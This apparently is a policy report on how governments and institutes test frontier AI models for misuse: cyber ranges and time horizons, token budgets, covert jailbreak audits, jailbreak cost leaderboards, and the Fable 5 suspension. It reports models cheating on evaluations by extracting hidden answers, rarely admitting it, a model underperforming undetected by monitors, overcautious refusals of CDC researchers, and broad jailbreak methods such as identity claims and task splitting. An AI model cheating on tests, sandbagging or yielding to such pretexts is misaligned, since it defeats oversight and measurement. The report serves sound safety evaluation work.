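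No one in Goiânia needed technical knowledge to spread the caesium. The accident suggests that a radiological device would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb, although the clean-up and panic could be very costly. A model might still help an attacker find a radioactive source, survive handling it or plan where to use it. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned about attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials, where the attacker wouldn't have to obtain any material.

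Outside researchers can test much of this without secret data, as Gupta and colleagues did in their trial of written attack plans. They found meaningful uplift in this field but not in chemistry or biology. That fits the third case in the table, where the material is easier to get and better planning matters more.

Anthropic gave no reason for dropping radiological and nuclear risks from its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. They note that Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no nuclear threshold. The closest one covers models that can automate the work of large research teams. It lists weapons development as an example, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under it. An alarming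 result from the NNSA would therefore not cross any threshold in the policy.

The policy reserves "catastrophic" for harms as severe as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A radiological attack would almost certainly be less severe, so the policy is consistent in leaving it out. But a government would treat a contaminated city centre as a national emergency, and it can't rely on a policy with that cut-off to find out whether a model makes a radiological attack more likely.

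## Testing for cyberattack uplift

A radiological attack requires a radioactive source, but many cyberattacks require only a computer and an internet connection. A model that can type commands and read the results can carry out such an attack itself, so its own ability is a better guide to uplift than it would be in biology. If a model takes over a certain kind of network in 60% of attempts with no human help, a beginner who could never do that unaided gains about 60 percentage points, as long as the model follows the order. A professional who already succeeds in 90% of attempts might only finish faster.

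Testers measure this ability in three main ways.

| Instrument | What the model has to do | What testers score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hacking challenges | Break into one small system and find a hidden string of characters | The share of attempts that succeed | Whether the model can link many steps together |
| Cyber ranges | Take over a simulated network, step by step | How many steps the model completes, and how often it finishes | Defenders, and the break-in that comes first |
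| Time horizons | Solve single challenges that take people anywhere from minutes to hours | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a set success rate | Ability beyond the longest challenge |

### Single challenges

The hidden string is called a flag, and security students have long competed to capture flags. A program checks the answer, so nobody has to judge its quality. AISI sorts its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 challenges AISI uses to compare new models with old ones. Of these, 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 are for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 are for experts with more than ten.

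The models could manage apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025, according to AISI. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges.

For its fuller tests, AISI gives a model five attempts at each challenge. Each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The model gets feedback on whether it has captured the flag but no hints about partial progress. This imitates an attack reasonably well, since an intruder can usually tell whether they have got in.

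These challenges are becoming too easy to measure further gains in capability. OpenAI has retired its own set and another older test because its models were solving nearly all the problems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also concludes that such challenges may be close to saturation and that testers need environments with active defenders.

Harder tests use real software flaws. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The model earns partial credit for progress toward arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on it, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish with open weights.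 Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never reached arbitrary code execution. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the score. On one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to take control. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws, so memory can't account for the whole improvement.

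### "The Last Ones"

Real attacks on companies take dozens of linked steps. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI normally runs ten attempts per model.

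| Model | Date of results | Attempts that finished | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
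| Leading US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best | 28.5 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. AISI and CAISI didn't name the leading US models in their July comparison, but they said four publicly released closed models had finished the range before Kimi K3 did.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI had better evidence of improvement from a second range, Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

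The model's earlier failure on Cooling Tower was a poor guide to its skill with industrial equipment. AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems an attacker has to cross first. A score on a cyber range shows how far a model got, so testers have to read the record of the attempt to learn why it stopped.

A low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. At a true success rate of 10%, an attacker who tried Kimi K3 on ten such networks would have about a 65% chance of taking over at least one. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus would therefore cost about $850.

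Published results for later models are less complete. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did only modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as writing exploits, but far better than Claude Opus 4.8. Britain's AISI has no pre-release result for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic withheld the model from it, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. AISI has moved on to harder networks, including Zero Energy, where two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

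### How fast the time horizon grows

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on many challenges as one number that testers can compare across models. AISI first works out how long each challenge would take a human expert. It timed people on more than a third of the challenges and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the challenges get longer.

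Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of ten-minute challenges, 80% of one-hour challenges and 40% of eight-hour challenges. Its 80% time horizon is one hour. On the same curve, its 50% horizon would be about five hours, so published horizons can't be compared unless they use the same success rate. AISI's main figures use 80%. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

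In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and a little over 90 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the challenges were too easy for them. The suite had only six challenges of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model doesn't fail even the longest challenges, its success rate doesn't fall, so there is no decline to fit the curve to.

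The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI had few human timings for the six longest challenges, and a faster or slower set of experts would have moved the horizon. The trend also depends on only a handful of models, although leaving out any one of them would have kept the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months. AISI's analysis of data from METR, a research non-profit that times software tasks, gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. That agreement makes the direction of the trend fairly secure, but not the latest rate, because both groups had trouble finding tasks long enough for the newest models.

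### What small test budgets hide

AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. A few years ago such a cap made little difference. AISI explained in March 2026 that models used to lose track of what they were doing or fail to recover from mistakes, so a bigger budget mostly made failed attempts longer.

On 3 July, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI cautioned that policymakers risk underestimating models if they rely on low-budget tests. *More compute, more capability*, the AISI study behind the warning, found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to about 14. About 8% of the individual challenges were solved only after a model had used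 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, as the longest challenge in the suite took 12 hours in May, but the general finding doesn't depend on it. McFadyen and colleagues saw the same pattern on several public tests outside cybersecurity, where newer models gained more from a large token budget than older ones did. Testing with an old token cap can therefore understate how fast models are improving as well as what they can do. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the trend at the lower budget were a doubling every 4.7 months, the trend at the higher budget would be a doubling about every three months.

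The low token cap on the 2-hour figure is a limit few attackers would face, except perhaps with much more expensive models. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at low budgets are informative about less-resourced misuse, and results at high budgets about well-resourced attackers. But at the price of AISI's Opus runs, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2 and 50 million cost about $43, so even an amateur with little money could afford either.

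A government with little money could still afford today's high-budget tests. At the same price, giving a model five attempts at each of the 96 challenges in AISI's full suite, with up to 50 million tokens an attempt, would cost at most about $20,000, and ten runs of The Last Ones would add $850. CAISI could pay that for every leading model out of its $10 million a year.

The cost of testing will grow, however. AISI found that when a task takes people twice as long, a model needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, a test that reaches the edge of a new model's ability will need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. After two years, the $20,000 would become roughly $240,000 to $700,000 per model at constant prices. Testing 20 models a year would then cost between $5 million and $14 million, which ranges from half of CAISI's entire budget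 to well over all of it. Falling prices and more efficient models would lower the cost, and developers might give testers free access. But a fixed budget will tend to fall behind, and tests that stop short of a model's full ability will make it look safer than it is.

Someone also has to write the longer challenges and time experts on them. If a challenge takes a week, each expert timed on it costs a week's pay. To save money, AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs and find the smallest budget that is still informative. It has also released a tool that stops running tests whose results have already settled. Until such methods are reliable, a tester with little money can at least report whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. If it was, the score is only a lower bound.

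Testers also have limited time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* says the institute chose automated tests early on, partly because it often has only a short period with a model before release. Executive Order 14409 gives American agencies at most 30 days. The agencies haven't published the token budget for the NSA's classified benchmark. Testers can run many attempts side by side, so a hundred 15-hour attempts need not take longer than one. But if a faulty tool holds the model back, they can't find the fault and repeat the test until the first run ends. If each attempt takes a week, they can complete at most four rounds in 30 days.

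The developer may also still be improving the model during that month. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview described a version that finished The Last Ones three times in ten and failed Cooling Tower. Within weeks, AISI had a newer version that did better on both. A government that spends its whole window on an early version may accurately score a model that nobody will use, so testers should keep some of the budget for the final version.

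### Simulated networks and real targets

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network in several ways. It has no defenders watching for intruders and no tools to detect them, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers deliberately built a route through the network. The model also starts inside, while a real attacker has to get in first.

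As a rough illustration, if an attacker gets a foothold in 5% of the networks they try, and a model then takes control of 60% of those when no one interferes, the overall success rate is 3%. If defenders catch half of the intrusions in time, it falls to 1.5%. CAISI accordingly concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

That conclusion is still worrying, because attackers can pick their victims. A criminal gang that sells stolen data can avoid banks with security teams and target small firms that have nobody on duty at night. Some features of real networks also make them easier to attack than a test range. RAND saw one model use the progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that cleans up badly after a break-in could therefore fall to the next attacker faster than tests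 on fresh networks would predict.

Tests on real software avoid some of these problems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular tested Astra before its release, and the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

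OpenAI's own experts got a more alarming result when they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of the kernel, or core, of a widely used operating system, and let it work without hints. Astra broke into a test build of the browser in 29 hours. That build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so the experts asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. It took control of the kernel in less than 12 hours.

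OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. It judged that Astra had reached this level. Irregular's results don't contradict that judgement outright, because the two teams used different targets and tools. OpenAI ran Astra with up to 64 helper agents. It hasn't named the products, so outsiders can't check how well protected they were. But two successes on real products are stronger evidence about real attacks than any number of completed cyber ranges, and only OpenAI had produced such successes.

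In Irregular's set of narrow challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% both in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evading detection. The lack of defenders may therefore be the biggest weakness of the ranges. AISI has said it is adding active defences to new ranges.

### The same skill in attack and defence

Companies test their network security by hiring people to break in. These testers need the same skills as criminals and take most of the same steps, until the end, when they write a report instead of taking the data. A high score on a cyber test therefore doesn't show whether the model will help attackers more than defenders.

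OpenAI gave models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally, to find out which first layers of defence it should strengthen. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software while its makers fix the flaws, because the list would also help intruders. OpenAI also had Astra write the reports and repairs for the browser and the operating system it had broken.

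The uplift formula assumes that defences stay the same, but they may change if defenders also use the model. If defenders use it to find and repair a flaw first, attackers with the same model gain nothing from that flaw, and attackers without the model do worse than before. A widely available model could in principle reduce successful attacks, depending on who gets it first and how fast they act. Defenders have to install each repair on every machine, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

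The delay between closed and open models matters because the developers of closed models can decide who uses the strongest abilities only until open models catch up. After that, anyone with the hardware can have something similar without safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. That estimate rests on a few models released before open models had matched Mythos Preview, so the next gap could be longer or shorter.

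Governments can best use a cyber score as a warning of how long defenders have to prepare. A high score on a cyber range in April suggests that weakly defended organisations have until sometime between August and November to improve their security, and it gives ministers a reason to arrange early patching before a model's release. A biology score is less useful for this, because a country can't raise its population's immunity in four months.

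### What an obedient model would change

Current cyber scores mix up how well a model can hack with whether it kept to the task. The clearest case is METR's (2026) attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. The model cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40, when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

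Cheating can make a capability score too high, when a model looks up the answer online and gets credit for hacking it can't do, or too low, when a model that could have solved the challenge honestly gets a zero for taking a forbidden shortcut. AISI has staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and CAISI built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model doesn't settle whether it cheated. These checks use up part of a short testing window.

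An obedient model would attack only the targets the tester gave it, and its score would measure what it can do when instructed. AISI could test with internet access on and the cyber classifiers off, as it does now, without the risk of agents acting outside the test.

An obedient model would also let testers measure how much their rules lower a model's score. Attackers don't follow an examiner's rules, so a test that forbids every shortcut may understate what they could do. A tester could run an obedient model against the same network twice in a sealed environment, first with strict limits and then with permission to use any route, and compare the scores. Testers can't make this comparison cleanly today because nobody can be sure that a current model would follow the rules in the first run.

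Testers would still have to state the model's limits clearly. In AISI's July tests, the agents were authorized to attack only the simulated networks, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told them explicitly how they could and couldn't use the internet. An obedient model that was unsure would stop and ask. If the test ran overnight with no one to answer, the model might sit idle until morning, and a careless tester could mistake the pause for a lack of skill.

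Reliable obedience would also help defenders. A hospital would be unwise to let an agent search its network for flaws if the agent might go on to attack a supplier. Without that risk, more organisations could use the strongest models on their own systems. Criminals would also get an agent that kept to its assigned task, but defenders would probably gain more because they have more to lose from an agent that doesn't.

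As in biology, the developer could still order the model to score low, and this might be hard to detect. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform without OpenAI's monitors detecting it in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. Testers can partly check for this in cyber, because they can easily rerun hundreds of challenges after release and compare the scores. But the public version's cyber classifiers will block much of the test, so the government would have to ask the developer to turn them off again.

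## Testing whether safeguards hold against the public

An ability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. To find out what the public could get from the same model, testers have to use the product as the public does, with every safeguard running, and try to extract dangerous help. This access test estimates the share of would-be attackers who could use the model. In the invented case of a hundred attackers, that share made the difference between one extra success in 125 years and one in two and a half years.

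A model can do well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. A model with no safeguards may be too weak to add anything to what people can already do. Good safeguards may make a strong model safe for public use, but it could still be very dangerous if someone stole it.

Even an obedient model needs to be tested for whether the public can get forbidden help from it. The model sees little more than the text that users type, so someone can still get that help by posing as a vetted scientist or disguising the request. Like Christiano's assistant who bought unwanted apples, a model that helps a convincing impostor is trying to do what its controller wants but is wrong about the facts.

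### The covert tests of spring 2026

The Government Accountability Office, which does audits for Congress, ran an access test on four of the most widely used AI platforms at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes the test.

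The Government Accountability Office (GAO) used survey and web traffic data to choose the four platforms. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. All four platforms resisted in some way, such as by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past this with common techniques and had usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO has kept the prompts and techniques secret, and its detailed findings don't name the platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

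GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosives would detonate. The plans also had errors, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match the intended event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO judged the plans largely viable, but its investigators had assembled them partly from outside sources and their own experience, and did not test every instruction.

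Gunmen have already used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

GAO ran one trial per platform. It agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance, that the tests captured a single moment, and that they couldn't support a ranking of the platforms. All four attempts succeeded, so if they all had the same chance of success, that chance was probably at least 40%. But GAO's results can't distinguish a rate of 40% from a rate of 100%, and the two would call for quite different responses.

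Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group without a model, and so had not measured uplift. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Anthropic is right about this, and the claim about weeks or months is the weakest part of the work. But GAO set out to learn whether members of the public could get attack-planning help that the companies say they block, and the objection doesn't affect its finding that they could.

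OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. It also gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 responses, and Astra generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified these results. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and Astra refused the prompts that had produced them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

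An attacker who keeps trying can get past a safeguard that rarely fails. Three bad answers in 325 is a failure rate under 1%, but if every prompt has an independent 1% chance of getting a forbidden answer, someone who sends 325 prompts has a 96% chance of getting at least one. Access tests should therefore report how much effort it takes to get the help, since a refusal rate per prompt understates the risk from a patient attacker.

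Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates accounts differently according to risk and that the paid American accounts GAO used had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. That is a sensible way to allocate moderation resources, but it means an attacker with an American address and a credit card faces lighter checks.

Covert testing keeps developers from treating government testers differently from the public, which would matter more if models were obedient. A developer that knew which accounts belonged to government testers could order an obedient model to refuse any doubtful request from those accounts, and the model would always do so. GAO's investigators looked like any other customers, so the companies could not give such an order.

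### How much effort it takes

AISI says it has found ways round the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. More encouragingly, its experts took much longer to do so on the newer of two models compared in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. They were looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, which is a method that works across a range of forbidden requests. The time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours, roughly a fortyfold increase, between models released six months apart.

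Seven hours is still one working day for a specialist. An amateur would presumably need much longer, or only a few minutes if the specialist published the method.

Government testers have also found weaknesses that led to better safeguards. CyberScoop reports that government red-teamers working with Anthropic found a universal jailbreak so severe that the company restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic said it learned from the work that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. GAO's covert testers, who don't see how the defences work, instead find out what customers can get.

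*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, puts a price on the effort. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts had guided, and ran them against four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results from July:

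| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The zeros are evidence only that FAR.AI's method failed. Another company reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 to American officials in June, though Anthropic may have fixed it before FAR.AI ran its tests. According to a Russian-language article on MirTesen, a platform that republishes news, AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. The source is weak, but the claim is consistent with AISI's statement about every model it has tested. FAR.AI deliberately used a basic set of attacks that other developers already defend against, whereas AISI's experts can invent their own.

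The gap between companies is harder to dismiss, because all four had the same published techniques to prepare for, and two of them blocked attacks that the other two did not. Cisco researchers saw a similar spread when they tried to get information about biological weapons from 15 models, with success rates ranging from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web. The public's access to dangerous information therefore seems to depend largely on how much work each developer has put into safeguards. FAR.AI adds that a user refused by one model can go to another.

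### Layers, and the cost of refusing the wrong people

Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. If the model does not refuse a harmful request, a classifier may still block it, or monitoring may detect a pattern across the account's conversations.

Suppose each of three layers of safeguards misses one dangerous conversation in five. If the misses are unrelated, only one dangerous conversation in 125 gets past all three. If the same false story gets past every layer, one in five still gets through. Testing the layers separately doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so testers also need to attack the whole product.

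Testers also need to know when each layer of safeguards acts. In GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. A suspension that late might still help the police, but the attacker would already have the plan. Two other companies removed parts of chat histories, and the auditors couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

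Stricter safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web. Doctors and attackers ask many of the same questions about how a virus spreads or survives, and a refusal during an outbreak could lead to deaths.

Suppose 100,000 biologists and ten would-be attackers use a model. A loose filter wrongly blocks 1% of the biologists and stops seven attackers, while a strict one blocks 5% and stops nine. The strict filter stops two more attackers but wrongly blocks 4,000 more biologists. That tradeoff may be good for questions about making a virus more transmissible and terrible for questions about ordinary laboratory technique.

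Testers should send harmless requests alongside dangerous ones and report how often the safeguards get each kind wrong, as Anthropic and the NNSA did with their nuclear classifier. A test that counted only successful attacks would give full marks to a model that refused everything. Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by vetting professionals and giving them looser limits, but this gives attackers a reason to steal or fake vetted accounts.

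### Which failures obedience would fix

If alignment turns out to be easy, models will stop breaking their developers' rules under pressure, which would eliminate one large class of jailbreaks. The argument that jailbreak testing would then be redundant assumes that all jailbreaks work this way.

The London organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models on 627 requests that an attack planner would need answered. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice and two provisionally passed. A single useful answer was apparently enough to fail, so the pass rate makes the models look worse than they typically behave, and the answer rates are more informative. Users who said they were terrorists planning an atrocity got a usable reply just under 2% of the time,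 while users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time.

In the 2% of cases, the user had announced the crime, so the model wasn't deceived. An obedient model told to refuse would bring that figure close to zero. The other 15 points came from a claim about identity that the models couldn't check. An obedient model would refuse researchers too if the developer's rule forbade such help to everyone, but if the rule exempted researchers, it would still help anyone who convincingly claimed to be one. The group's founder, Adam Hadley, said a model that refuses only the self-declared terrorist "has been made polite" rather than safe.

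| What goes wrong | Why the user gets help | With an obedient model |
|---|---|---|
| Odd wording or persistence defeats a trained refusal | The model breaks the developer's rule | Mostly disappears |
| A user poses as an entitled customer | The model applies the rule to false facts | Remains |
| A user splits a task into harmless-looking parts | No single request breaks the rule | Mostly remains, though monitoring across conversations can help |
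| The model doesn't see that a technical question is dangerous | The model misjudges the request | Remains until models' judgement improves |
| The developer or a business customer sets loose rules | The rule allows the help | Remains |

GAO withheld its techniques, so it is unclear how its successes would divide among these rows. Outsiders can't tell whether the investigators made the models break their rules or fooled them about the purpose of the requests. Walsh leans toward the second explanation. He told FedScoop that current technology can't work out "the morals or the cause behind the question." He told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us" but AI making it easier for people to harm one another.

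Better models might become good at spotting liars, and then more of the table would no longer apply. But they would have only the conversation to judge from, and a careful liar can write exactly what an honest scientist would. The evidence that would distinguish them, such as a laboratory's registration or a delivery address, is outside the chat.

If alignment is easy, testers would therefore have much less need for automated searches like FAR.AI's for jailbreak wordings. They would instead look for gaps in the developer's rules, invent false identities that satisfy those rules, and try to get through the vetting process. This might cost less than today's testing, but it would depend more on people who know how criminals and smugglers operate. A government can find such people in its own police and intelligence services.

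### Models without a gatekeeper

None of these safeguards restricts someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Attackers don't have to remove the refusals themselves, because others have already shared copies without them. Developers call these copies "abliterated", and all 13 that Tech Against Terrorism tested failed. The group's researchers say people can strip the safety measures from leading models within three days.

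If a closed model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can use an open one, so the closed model's safeguards prevent only the uplift it would give beyond the best open model. Suppose the closed model would raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points and the open model by 0.3. The refusal then removes 0.1 points of uplift instead of 0.4. AISI estimated that closed models led open ones in hacking by four to seven months.

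Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test, before releasing each model, how hard its safeguards are to remove, and to publish the results. It also wants them to filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data. Unlike every safeguard above, filtering limits what the model can do instead of who can use it. Testers would have to test the model's abilities and find out whether an attacker could train the missing knowledge back in.

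## What governments do with a test result

On 26 October 2026 AISI published a test of data filtering, in which a developer removes hazardous material from a model's training data. The test covered open-weight models that work with proteins. AISI found filtering effective and selective, but thought fine-tuning might undo it. The test makes people safer only if a developer or a government acts on this finding. A developer could use it to decide whether its next model is safe to publish, and a government could use it to decide how far to trust developers who rely on filtering.

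Governments can act on a misuse result in several ways, which differ most in whether they still help once a comparable model is free to download.

| Action | Who has to act | Does it help against someone with a comparable open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a safeguard | The developer | No |
| Delay a release or limit it to trusted partners | The developer, sometimes at a government's request | Only by giving defenders time before such a model exists |
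| Warn defenders | The government or the developer | Yes, if the defenders respond |
| Strengthen wider protections, such as software repairs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Software makers, network owners, DNA suppliers and lawmakers | Yes |
| Order the developer to withdraw a model | The government | No |

Developers do fix safeguards, as Anthropic did when it rebuilt its defences after government testers found a universal jailbreak. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hadas Gold, CNN, 2026) reports that some companies also delayed the wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could repair their software first. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to "a small group of trusted partners", according to *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026). OpenAI added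 that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Earlier that month the government had placed much stricter limits on Anthropic.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, under Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Anyone who got past all of them could use a model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

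According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards before its release, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

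The government has never published its full reasons. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks would soon give the public dangerous hacking abilities.

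Anthropic answered that the bypass gave attackers no uplift, because they could already get the same help elsewhere. It tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

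Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but CyberScoop also reports that the abilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The officials' stronger argument was that if a company could get round the safeguards within days of release, a criminal might later do so more thoroughly. But a narrow bypass is weak evidence that a universal one is close. Anthropic had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says Amazon's method only got requests within that margin through.

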